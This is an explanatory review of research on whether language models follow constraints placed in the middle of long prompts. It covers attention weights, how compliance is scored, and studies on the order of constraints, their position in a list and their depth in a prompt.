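# Constraints in the middle of long prompts: position, attention bias and its correction

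## What does it mean for a constraint to be in the middle, and how is its neglect measured?

A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. The pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. In a chat product, the prompt usually starts with a system prompt, which the developer writes and the customer does not normally see, followed by the customer's message. Many sentences in a prompt are constraints, or requirements on the answer, such as "keep it under 200 words", "reply in French", or "do not mention competitors".

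Many people suspect that models are most likely to break constraints in the middle of a long prompt. This suspected effect is called "lost in the middle", after a 2023 finding that models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in between. That finding was about documents. Whether position affects constraints in the same way is a separate question that needs to be stated carefully.

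A shop might run a support assistant whose system prompt has an introduction of 200 tokens, fifteen rules that average 20 tokens each, and a product manual of 5,400 tokens. The customer's question adds 100 more, for a total of 6,000. Rule eight is "never quote a price".

### Three meanings of position

List rank is a constraint's position within a list of constraints. Rule eight has seven rules above it and seven below, so by list rank it is exactly in the middle. Depth is how far into the whole prompt a constraint appears, measured in tokens or as a share of the prompt's length. About 340 tokens come before rule eight, so its depth is 6 percent, near the start of the prompt. Slot is the part of the input that contains the constraint: the system prompt, the user message, an attached document or a tool description (text that tells a model how to call an outside program). Rule eight is in the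 system prompt.

The shop can change any of these and leave the wording of the rule alone:

| Arrangement | List rank | Depth | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, rules, manual, question | 8 of 15 | 6% | system prompt |
| Introduction, manual, rules, question | 8 of 15 | 96% | system prompt |
| Rules inserted halfway through the manual | 8 of 15 | 51% | system prompt |
| The same, with the price rule moved to the top of the list | 1 of 15 | 48% | system prompt |
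| System prompt ends after the introduction; the rest goes into the user message | 8 of 15 | 6% | user message |

An experiment can easily change two kinds of position at once. Lengthening a list of rules, for example, pushes its last rules deeper into the prompt. Moving a constraint from the system prompt to an attached document changes where it sits in the text, but it also changes the special marker tokens around it and lowers the authority that developers train models to give it.

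The length of the prompt matters too, because a result from short prompts is weak evidence about long ones. *Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) built its prompts by appending seven or nine constraints to a short task, such as "write a story". The fourth of seven constraints is in the middle of the list, but it has only a few sentences on either side. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) paired the system prompts of 50 working applications with user requests, and the resulting instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

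Constraints also differ in where in the answer they have to act. "End with a greeting" applies once, at the end, while "never quote a price" applies in every sentence. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) separates the place where a rule acts from the rule's position in the list by making each rule a word substitution in a meaningless text. Each occurrence of the word is then one trial, with a known rule number and a known place in the answer.

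### How attention works

Most explanations of position effects go through attention, the operation that carries information from one token to another inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which the network revises in a series of steps called layers. At each layer the network computes three further vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. The better the query of one token matches the key of another, the more of the second token's value goes into the update of the first. For token *i* and an earlier token *j*:

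$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The share *a* is the attention weight. The sums stop at token *i* because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

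Suppose the text is "never quote prices", with one token per word and keys of four entries, so that the square root of *d* is 2. Let the query of "prices" be (1, 1, 1, 1), and let the keys of the three words be (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The products of query and key are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing them by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so two thirds of the update to "prices" comes from "never". The word "quote" cannot draw on "prices", which comes after it, and "never" has nothing before it, so its weight on itself is 1.

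One such calculation is an attention head. The original network ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, and its encoder and decoder had six layers each. Each head learns its own way of producing queries, keys and values, so there is no single number for "the attention on rule eight". Researchers use attention mass, the sum of the weights that fall on a span of text (0.910 for "never quote" in the example). They have to choose which heads and layers to average over and which tokens to measure from.

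These numbers are small in long prompts. If a head spread its attention evenly over the shop's 6,000 tokens, the roughly five tokens of rule eight would receive less than a tenth of one percent. The weights add up to 1, so when one span gains mass, others lose it. Part of a span's mass depends on its position rather than its content. This is called positional attention bias, and in several models it is high at both ends of the input and low in between. Attention mass is measured inside the model, but neglect of a constraint shows up in the answers.

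### Scoring compliance

The compliance rate is the share of cases in which an answer meets a constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made it easy to measure, with 541 prompts built around 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as word counts, forbidden words and a required closing phrase. Some cases are still borderline. For example, a model that has to end an email with a given phrase may print the phrase in bold, which a plain text match counts as a failure. The paper therefore also reports a loose score, which accepts an answer if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions with the bold marks or the first line removed. The loose score can err in the other direction, because an answer over its word limit may pass once a line is removed.

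A program can search the support assistant's replies for a currency sign followed by digits. It will miss a price described as "about what you'd pay for a good lunch", and it will wrongly flag a reply that repeats the sum on the customer's own receipt. Rules about meaning need a person or a judge model, which is a second language model that reads the answer and decides whether it follows the rule. Where they can, Qi and colleagues use a judge model to find the relevant passage and a program to measure it.

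Judge models can be lenient. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) scored the same kind of answers with a program and with a judge model, GPT-4o, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint. With five constraints, the program passed 57.4 percent of answers and GPT-4o passed 81.5 percent. With ten, they passed 21.3 and 65.7 percent. The judge's scores were too high, and they fell by only 16 points where the program's fell by 36. A lenient judge would shrink a position effect in the same way. If it missed half of all violations, true compliance rates of 90 percent at the top of a list and 70 percent in the middle would be measured as 95 and 85 percent.

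Judges do better in other comparisons. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 between its judge and human annotators on constraints of meaning, against 0.94 between the two humans. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, programs and judge agents both matched manual assessment on more than 92 percent of constraint items. However, an agreement figure does not show whether the errors tend in one direction, which matters a good deal for a position curve.

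Researchers also choose between scoring per constraint and scoring all at once. Write *s* = 1 if answer *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not, for *m* answers with *n* constraints each:

$$\text{per constraint} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{all at once} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The share of single constraints a model meets can be much higher than the share of its answers that meet every constraint. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tests, with seven constraints in mixed order, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct met 56.9 percent of the single constraints, but only 2.9 percent of its answers met all seven. Most of that gap comes from multiplication, because seven independent constraints, each met 56.9 percent of the time, would all be met about 1.9 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that follows each of fifteen rules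 95 percent of the time follows all of them in fewer than half of its replies.

The all-at-once score is nearly useless for studying position because it does not identify which constraint failed. Such a study needs the per-constraint rate at each position. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), for example, computes one rate for all first instructions, one for all second instructions, and so on.

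That breakdown is informative only if the order varies. In the same test by Zeng and colleagues, the model met 30 percent of length constraints and 78 percent of content constraints, such as adding a postscript. If the length limit were always in the middle of the list, compliance would drop sharply there even if position had no effect. Fifteen rules can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion orders, too many to test. Rotating the shop's list through fifteen starting points puts every rule at every rank exactly once, but most rules keep the same neighbours. Random shuffling changes the neighbours as well. The equivalent test for depth moves the same rule to different points in the same surrounding text.

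Compliance scores can also mislead when the test questions rarely trigger the constraint. The price rule is at risk only when the customer asks what something costs, so a test set full of questions about opening hours would show near-perfect compliance at any position. Qi and colleagues leave conditional constraints out of the score when nothing has triggered them. Random variation can also look like an effect of position. With 500 answers per position and a true compliance rate of 80 percent, the difference between two positions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a dip of three or four points could easily be chance.

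### Where the question comes from

The finding about documents comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. For each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system had picked as relevant but which did not contain the answer. The experiment varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted how often a correct answer appeared in the output.

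They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-1.3, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B, along with longer-context versions of the first two. The longer-context versions performed almost identically to the standard ones on inputs that fitted both. The table below shows accuracy with 20 passages, which is roughly 3,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For reference, the outer columns show accuracy with no passages and with only the correct passage.

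| Model | No passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |

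The result became famous because of the first row, where GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in tenth place than with no passages at all. Liu and colleagues describe the curve as U-shaped, with a primacy advantage for early material and a recency advantage for late material, terms from the psychology of human memory. The pattern is weaker in the other rows. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct lose less than five points between their best and worst positions, and LongChat-13B barely recovers at the end. The distractors lowered MPT-30B-Instruct's score far more than position did. Even its best score with 20 passages is 25 points below its score with the right passage alone.

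The U-shape persisted with random distractors, and with shuffled distractors plus a note in the prompt that the order was random. GPT-4 scored higher on a sample of 500 questions but showed the same dip in the middle. The Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters also had the U-shape, while the 7-billion-parameter models were more accurate only at the end. A second task was to look up a random key in a list of up to 300 key-value pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, but most of the other models again did worst in the middle. Stating the key both before and after the list made all models nearly perfect on this task, but the same change hardly affected the curve in the document task.

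All of these models are now several generations old. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found a different pattern. Models mostly favoured text near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the original design, with 20 documents and the same five positions, to test models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2 on questions in several languages.

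These experiments moved the answer, not a constraint. In Liu and colleagues' document prompts, the instruction to answer well and from the search results only was always at the top, and the question was at the end. Finding an answer also differs from following a constraint. A question about the first Nobel Prize in physics shares words with the passage that answers it, and the model needs that passage for one short reply. A customer's message may contain nothing that resembles "never quote a price", and the model has to follow that rule throughout its reply, along with fourteen others. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) offers the hypothesis that the effect may be strongest where a question points to a single target, and that a standing rule has no such cue.

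The two reference columns carry over to constraints. "No passage" corresponds to how often the assistant avoids quoting prices when nobody has told it to, and "right passage alone" corresponds to how often it obeys the price rule when that is the only rule. If those two rates are close, moving the rule around a prompt can reveal very little.

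## Within a list of constraints, are the middle ones followed less often?

None of the five main experiments on position within a list found that constraints in the middle were followed less often than those at both ends. They found an advantage for early constraints, an advantage for late ones in some models, or no consistent pattern. However, three of the five used measures that could not have revealed a dip in the middle, so together they are weaker evidence against one than they seem.

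### Putting the hard constraints first

Zeng and colleagues sorted constraints by difficulty. They took 200 tasks, attached ten different sets of seven constraints to each, and put every set into 12 orders, which makes 24,000 prompts. A type of constraint counted as hard if models often failed it. To describe an order with a single number, they compared it pair by pair with the order that runs from hardest to easiest:

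$$\text{difficulty-order index} = \frac{N_{\text{same}} - N_{\text{reversed}}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of constraints, and the denominator is the number of pairs they form. The numerator is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first minus the number with the easier one first.

Suppose a prompt has a word limit (the hardest), a required keyword, and a postscript (the easiest). They form three pairs and can stand in six orders:

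| Order | Harder one first | Easier one first | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, keyword, postscript | 3 pairs | 0 pairs | 1 |
| Limit, postscript, keyword | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Keyword, limit, postscript | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Keyword, postscript, limit | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Postscript, limit, keyword | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Postscript, keyword, limit | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The index describes the order of the whole list and only partly determines which constraint is in the middle. In a list of three, the middle constraint may be the easiest or the hardest when the index is 0.33. At both 1 and −1, the keyword constraint is in the middle, because reversing the list leaves its middle item in place. The same holds for seven constraints, so the paper's main comparison, between hard-first and easy-first order, never moves the fourth constraint.

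The table shows compliance rates for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at the two extremes. The last two columns come from a second setting, in which the user states the task and then adds one constraint per message. The model gives a new answer after each constraint, but only its final answer counts toward the compliance rate.

| Constraint type | One prompt, easy first | One prompt, hard first | Many turns, easy first | Many turns, hard first |
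|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language of the reply | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| No commas | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% | 57.8% | 85.1% |
| Upper or lower case | 49.6% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Start or end of the reply | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |
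| All constraints | 53.3% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% |

In a single prompt, putting the hard constraints first raised compliance by 7.7 points. The published percentages imply that language and comma constraints account for 64 percent of that gain, although they made up only 2,000 of the 14,000 constraints in each row. The other six types together gained about three points.

Some of the changes look like a primacy effect. Language and comma constraints are hard for this model, so the hard-first order moved them towards the front, where the model followed them more often. Content and start-or-end constraints, the two types that the paper ranks as easiest, moved towards the back and were followed less often. But keyword and format constraints are also fairly easy, and they improved by nine and seven points, which rank alone does not explain. The constraints that come before a given one may also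 matter, or the broad types may mix easier and harder constraints that moved in different directions.

The other models behaved similarly to varying degrees. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score differed by about five points between the extremes, and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct did clearly better with hard-first lists only when there were nine constraints.

Zeng and colleagues also checked whether different orders with the same index give different results. Three sets of orders with an index of −0.05 gave LLaMA3-8B between 55.5 and 56.9 percent. That cannot rule out a middle dip either, because these are averages over the whole list. If every constraint lost ten points whenever it stood in the middle, moving one out would move another in, and the average would stay the same. The paper reports no compliance rate by rank. (Its analysis of how strongly each constraint influenced the answer found no middle dip,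 but influence is a different measurement.)

The often-quoted 25 percent effect of ordering comes from the setting with many turns, where LLaMA3-8B gained 26 points and LLaMA3-70B about 25. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives it as the reason for shuffling constraints within single prompts, but the relevant figure for a fixed list of rules in a system prompt is the 7.7 points. The pattern over many turns is also quite different. Compliance with content constraints rose from 17 to 87 percent when they came last, and compliance with length constraints fell from 63 to 44 percent when they came first. A likely reason is that the model rewrites its answer at every turn, so a postscript added in the first draft has to survive six more rewrites that one requested in the last message avoids.

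### Lists of hundreds of rules

The clearest evidence of primacy comes from much longer lists. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Each word was a separate rule of the form "Include the exact word", and a program checked the result. Their benchmark, IFScale, raised the number of rules in steps of ten and ran each list length five times with different samples of words.

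To measure primacy, they divided each list into thirds and compared errors at the two ends:

$$\text{primacy ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate in the last third}}{\text{error rate in the first third}}$$

With 150 rules, each third holds 50. If a model misses five words from the first third and ten from the last, the error rates are 10 and 20 percent and the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model does equally well on the first and last thirds. The middle third doesn't affect the ratio, which would still be 2 whether the model missed two words there or forty. Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured errors in the middle third but published only the ratio, so their results show primacy but not whether the middle is worse than the end.

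The primacy ratio started low, peaked at around 150 to 200 rules, and fell in most models. The table gives accuracy (the share of required words that appeared in the report) and the primacy ratio.

| Model | 100 rules | 250 rules | 500 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0%, 3.37 | 44.5%, 2.89 | 27.2%, 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.4%, 1.74 | 16.6%, 1.48 | 8.5%, 1.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2%, 1.31 | 9.3%, 1.15 | 6.7%, 1.05 |
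| Claude Opus 4 | 94.6%, 0.28 | 67.9%, 1.49 | 44.6%, 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4%, 0.17 | 84.8%, 1.67 | 68.9%, 1.78 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 98.2%, 0.00 | 97.8%, 2.33 | 62.8%, 1.69 |

Some of the low ratios mean very little. With 100 rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of 0.17 is based on about eight missed words out of 500 over five runs. At 250 rules, where most models fail often enough to measure, 21 of the 23 model settings had a ratio above 1. The two exceptions were Claude models in reasoning mode. At 500 rules, all 23 were above 1.

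The paper interprets the fall in the ratio at high counts as a change from selective to uniform failure, in which a model given too many rules drops them regardless of position. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a ratio of error rates has to approach 1 when nearly every rule is failed. Llama 4 Scout failed 93.3 percent of 500 rules. Even if it had failed every rule in the last two thirds of the list, its error rate in the first third would have been 80 percent, and the ratio would have been only 1.25.

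Compliance rates show a different pattern. If the rate for the middle third is halfway between the other two, the figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku imply that with 100 rules it included about 59 percent of the words from the first third of the list and 28 percent from the last. With 500 rules, the same calculation gives about 16 percent and 1 percent. The gap in percentage points halved, but nearly all the words the model still included came from the first two thirds of the list. Putting important rules early may therefore matter even when the ratio is close to 1.

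A model may also follow keyword rules near the front of a list more often because it works through the words in order as it writes and stops before the end, which has little to do with how it reads the prompt. In the longest lists, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens for 500 required words. Most errors were omissions, which fits this explanation, but the benchmark did not record where in the report each word appeared. Kutomanov's word-substitution test avoids this problem.

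The peak at 150 to 200 rules applies to models from mid-2025. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun of the benchmark in which newer models did far better. This is a blog post from a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, so it is weak evidence for the exact size of the gain. Still, if primacy appears when a model begins to fail, stronger models should reach their peak at longer lists. There is some evidence for this in the 2025 results. With 50 rules, the six models that included fewer than 85 percent of the words had ratios between 1.44 and 2.15, while the strongest models made almost no errors.

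### Lists of up to twenty constraints

A support assistant with fifteen rules has a much shorter list than these, and its rules are more varied than a list of words. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, a benchmark from January 2026, is closer to that case. It asked seven models for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos. Each of its 4,000 prompts listed 1 to 20 constraints in the system prompt, drawn from a pool of 21, such as "keep paragraphs short" or "avoid superlatives you cannot support". It used every possible order for lists of up to three constraints and shuffled the longer ones.

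The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did better on constraints near the start, while Mixtral-8x7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones. The paper suggests that the second group may share a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, but this could not be checked for the closed models.

The way the benchmark computes compliance by rank complicates both findings. For each rank, it pools every prompt whose list is long enough to have that rank:

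$$\text{compliance at rank } p = \frac{\text{answers that meet the constraint at rank } p}{\text{answers to prompts with at least } p \text{ constraints}}$$

Rank 1 therefore includes lists of every length, while rank 20 includes only the longest. Suppose a model meets 95 percent of constraints in lists of up to ten and 85 percent in longer lists, whatever their rank. With equal numbers of prompts at each length, it would meet 90 percent of constraints at rank 1 and 85 percent at rank 15, which looks like primacy. Nearly all the models did worse when lists had more than 15 constraints, so some of the reported primacy probably comes from pooling lists of different lengths. The recency in the other three models is harder to dismiss, because pooling lowers the results at later ranks.

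Pooling lists of different lengths would also blur a dip in the middle, because rank 10 is the last place in a list of ten and the middle of a list of nineteen, and the curve averages the two. A ceiling effect reduces the signal further. Llama-3.1-8B met ten of the 21 constraint types more than 99 percent of the time, and a constraint that is almost always met cannot show an effect of position.

Claude and Gemini also showed a sharp rise in compliance at rank 19 and a sharp fall at rank 20. This could well be an artefact of small samples. If the 4,000 prompts are spread evenly over the 20 list lengths, each model has about 400 answers at rank 19 and 200 at rank 20. At a true compliance rate of 90 percent, the difference between those two ranks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a jump of five points could be chance. Across 20 ranks and seven models, larger jumps are likely to appear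 somewhere by chance too.

Two models could show the same jump by chance because they received the same prompts, and the sampling did not directly balance which constraint appeared at which rank. Claude and Gemini both had trouble with the target readability score (60 and 54 percent compliance) and with arranging the text in dashed lists (66 and 42 percent). If those constraints were rare at rank 19 and common at rank 20, both curves would jump together. However, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 8B were even worse at dashed lists (34 and 7 percent), and the paper does not describe the jump in them, which counts against this explanation.

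A real recency effect does not explain the fall either. The constraint at rank 20 is always last in its list, while the one at rank 19 is last in only about half of its cases, so if being last helped, compliance should be higher at rank 20 than at rank 19. Without compliance figures for individual constraints at those two ranks, the jump is not a sound basis for arranging a prompt.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* has the most direct test for a middle dip. It gave five open models 538 prompts, each with ten constraints in shuffled order, and checked the answers with a program. Compliance fell as lists grew, from 88 percent with two constraints to 66 percent with ten for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 56 to 39 percent for Mixtral-8x7B. The paper tested whether a middle dip could explain the fall, since longer lists have more middle positions, and found no consistent relationship between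 a constraint's position and compliance across models. Models generally followed middle constraints no less often than the first or last.

The paper gives no figures for individual ranks, so we can't tell how small a dip it could have detected. With 538 answers and a compliance rate of 66 percent, the difference between two ranks has a standard error of about 2.9 points. A dip of 15 or 20 points would have been obvious, but a five-point dip at a single rank could have been missed.

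Vasileva tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on shuffled lists of 1 to 12 constraints drawn from a pool of 36 types. A program checked whether the models followed each constraint. For each list length from 2 to 12, Vasileva calculated the correlation between a constraint's position in the list and its pass rate. The absolute correlations averaged 0.029, or about 0.1 percent of the variance. Five of the eleven correlations were statistically significant, but not all had the same sign. Later constraints did slightly better in lists of 3 and 11, and slightly worse in lists of 5 and 10.

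This is good evidence against a general primacy or recency effect in short lists, but it is almost no evidence about whether the middle constraints are followed less often, because this kind of correlation measures a steady rise or fall from first to last. If five constraints had compliance rates of 60, 50, 40, 50 and 60 percent in that order, the correlation would be zero.

The small share of variance explained may also understate how much position matters. Whether an answer meets a constraint depends on many things, so even a useful predictor explains little of the variance. In lists of five, the correlation was −0.073, so position explained about half a percent of the variance. If each observation is a single pass or fail and about half are passes, that corresponds to a drop of roughly ten percentage points between the first constraint and the fifth. If the calculation used pass rates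 averaged over the models, the drop would be smaller. The changes in the correlation's sign are a better reason to doubt a position effect than the small share of variance.

If a prompt asks for the word "telephone" and forbids the letter "e", one constraint has to fail regardless of its position. Vasileva included 444 impossible prompts of this kind to see which constraint models give up. Models included the required words in 73 percent of cases but never obeyed the ban on a letter. When a ban on digits clashed with a demand for numbers that add up to a given sum, models obeyed the ban 91 percent of the time and never met the demand for the sum. The content of the constraints explains these choices well, so a test of position should leave such pairs out. Milder conflicts are harder to exclude. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* calls two constraints a soft conflict if they are difficult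 but possible to satisfy together. Longer lists contain a greater number of difficult pairs, but the typical pair is no more difficult. The paper's average conflict score rises from 0.24 with two constraints to 2.03 with ten, but it adds up failures over all pairs and divides by the number of constraints, so it grows automatically with the list. Divided by the number of other constraints in the list, the score stays at about 0.23.

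### Why the findings differ

| Study | Constraints per list | Order | Reported pattern | Could it reveal a middle dip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 7 or 9 | Sorted by difficulty | Better with hard ones first | No, only averages over the list |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | 10 to 500 | Random | Primacy in long lists | No, the ratio omits the middle third |
| *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* | 1 to 20 | Shuffled | Primacy or recency, depending on the model | Only a large one, because it pools list lengths |
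| *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* | 10 | Shuffled | No consistent pattern | Yes, and it found none |
| Vasileva | 2 to 12 | Shuffled | No consistent direction | No, it tests for a straight line |

The most obvious difference between these results is the number of constraints. Strong primacy appears in lists of 50 to 250 keyword rules, while the two null results come from lists of at most twelve. IFScale's ten-rule lists do not help compare the two ranges, because each model was tested on only 50 rules in total at that length and made at most a handful of errors.

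However, a high failure rate is not enough to produce primacy. Vasileva's models failed more than half of all constraints but did not consistently follow the early ones more often. The kind of constraint probably matters too. Each of 200 required words has to be fitted into the report separately, so a model that works through them in order will tend to omit the last ones. A constraint like "Use no commas" applies to every sentence, so there is no similar order to work through.

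Differences between model families explain less than they seem to, because a model's positional preference seems to change with the kind of list. Two of the studies tested both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found opposite patterns. In the study with 100 keyword rules, both models were more than two and a half times as likely to miss a word from the last third of the list as from the first. In the study with up to 20 varied constraints, both did better on the later ones.

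Averaging over models can still hide real differences. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* share three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B). The second paper found primacy in the two Llamas and recency in Mixtral, which is compatible with the first paper's report of no consistent relationship across models. Vasileva's correlations pool 15 models, so opposite tendencies could cancel out there too.

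Shuffling explains part of the disagreement with Zeng and colleagues. In a shuffled list, a hard constraint is equally likely to come before or after an easy one, so the benefit of a hard-first order averages out. But if hard constraints gained a lot from being at the front, the results should still show some primacy effect. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* may not have found one because of its choice of constraints. Its benchmark removed the constraint on the language of the reply and two on letter case, which were difficult to combine with the others. In Zeng and colleagues' test, the language constraint gained the most from an early place, at 39 points.

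The scoring method probably matters less here. The two null results and the two clearest order effects all come from studies that used programs to score responses. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* used a judge model for some constraints and counted a score of half or more as full compliance, which would tend to flatten its curves rather than create a preference for one end.

In short lists, the number of constraints affects compliance much more, and more regularly, than their order does. In Vasileva's data, each added constraint multiplied the average compliance rate by about 0.92, so it fell from 72 percent with one constraint to 41 percent with eight and 29 percent with twelve. Those constraints were deliberately difficult, and compliance with ordinary business rules would start higher. If rule eight of fifteen often fails, a developer has more reason to suspect the number of rules,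 or the wording of rule eight, than its position.

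## Is a constraint buried in a long prompt followed less often?

Very few experiments have measured compliance with the same constraint at several depths in a long prompt. The closest test, on models released in 2026, found no drop in compliance in the middle of a 250-line file of instructions. Compliance falls more clearly when the model has additional work to do or a long answer to write, which are both often the case with long prompts.

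### One rule at five depths

The test in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* used Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a Claude model read and edit a software project's files. At the start of a session, Claude Code reads a file of standing rules written by developers. The rule under test told the model to begin every new or changed function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked", and a program checked each function for it. Without the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to none of 524 functions, so any compliance came from the rule.

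The rule stood on one of five lines in a 250-line file, with 50 sessions for each line:

| Line of the rule | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that complied | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

The middle line did 3.7 points worse than the top and 2.2 points better than the bottom. A statistical test for a dip or a bulge in the middle found neither (p = 0.94). The only possible pattern is a slight advantage for the top line, which could also be chance.

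The paper says its data rule out effects of position above about six points. That claim is too strong for the top and bottom lines, which differed by 5.9 points with a margin of error of about the same size, so the true gap could be anything from zero to nearly 12. The evidence is stronger against a U-shape, in which the middle is worse than both ends, because with the same margin of error the middle line is unlikely to be more than about four points worse than the bottom one. The real margins are probably somewhat wider, because functions written in the same session are not independent.

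A harder test of two other models put the rule on the middle line and added a second file of instructions that contained a contradictory rule. Compliance went from 54.9 to 57.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 82.0 to 81.2 percent for Opus 4.7. Neither change was statistically significant.

However, these five lines cover only a small part of the possible depths. The model reads the file first and then reads and writes code, so by the time it writes most functions, all five lines are probably near the start of its input. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often a model follows a rule with 50,000 tokens on either side.

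Some recent models still have trouble with facts in the middle. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) placed facts at different depths in long texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted them almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5-mini fell to about 80 percent at the midpoint, and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered only about half of the questions that required an inference from facts in the middle. Without comparable results by depth for constraints, we can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 would also break a rule placed there.

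### Depth, length and workload

A long prompt can lower compliance for at least three reasons: the constraint is deep in the text, the whole text is long, and the model has more to do. The support assistant from the first section, whose rule eight forbids quoting prices, shows how these reasons differ.

| Version of the prompt | Tokens before rule eight | Tokens between the rule and the answer | Total tokens | Work |
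|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 340 | 5,640 | 6,000 | One question |
| Manual moved ahead of the rules | 5,740 | 240 | 6,000 | One question |
| Manual twice as long | 340 | 11,040 | 11,400 | One question |
| Customer asks five short questions | 340 | 5,640 | 6,000 | Five questions |

A test cannot vary only a rule's depth. If the prompt's total length stays the same, moving the rule deeper also brings it closer to the answer.

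Benchmarks for long prompts mostly vary the prompt's length. *LIFBench* (2024) has 2,766 instructions and six input lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, but it always puts the instruction at the end of the prompt, so it cannot measure how the instruction's depth affects compliance. Many of its tasks also ask the model to find an item in a list or a document, which may get harder as the input grows.

The study of configuration files tested length separately by keeping the rule on line 2 and varying the file from 25 to 500 lines. Compliance was 60.0 percent with 25 lines, 65.2 with 100, 67.7 with 250 and 64.0 with 500. The statistics favour no effect of length by a factor of about ten, which is stronger than the evidence on position. However, 500 lines is short compared with a book-length document.

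Longer prompts also tend to come with harder tasks. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gave coding agents tasks at eight levels of difficulty, with more interdependent repairs at higher levels. From the first level to the eighth, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the success rate fell from 83.4 to 23.1 percent. Length explains little of that fall. Among runs with prompts of 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, success still fell by 58 points, and within a single level, success was only slightly lower for longer prompts. These figures measure whether the code worked, not whether the model followed a constraint, and the experiment did not set prompt length directly. Still, any comparison of how often rules fail in long and short agent sessions should account for task difficulty.

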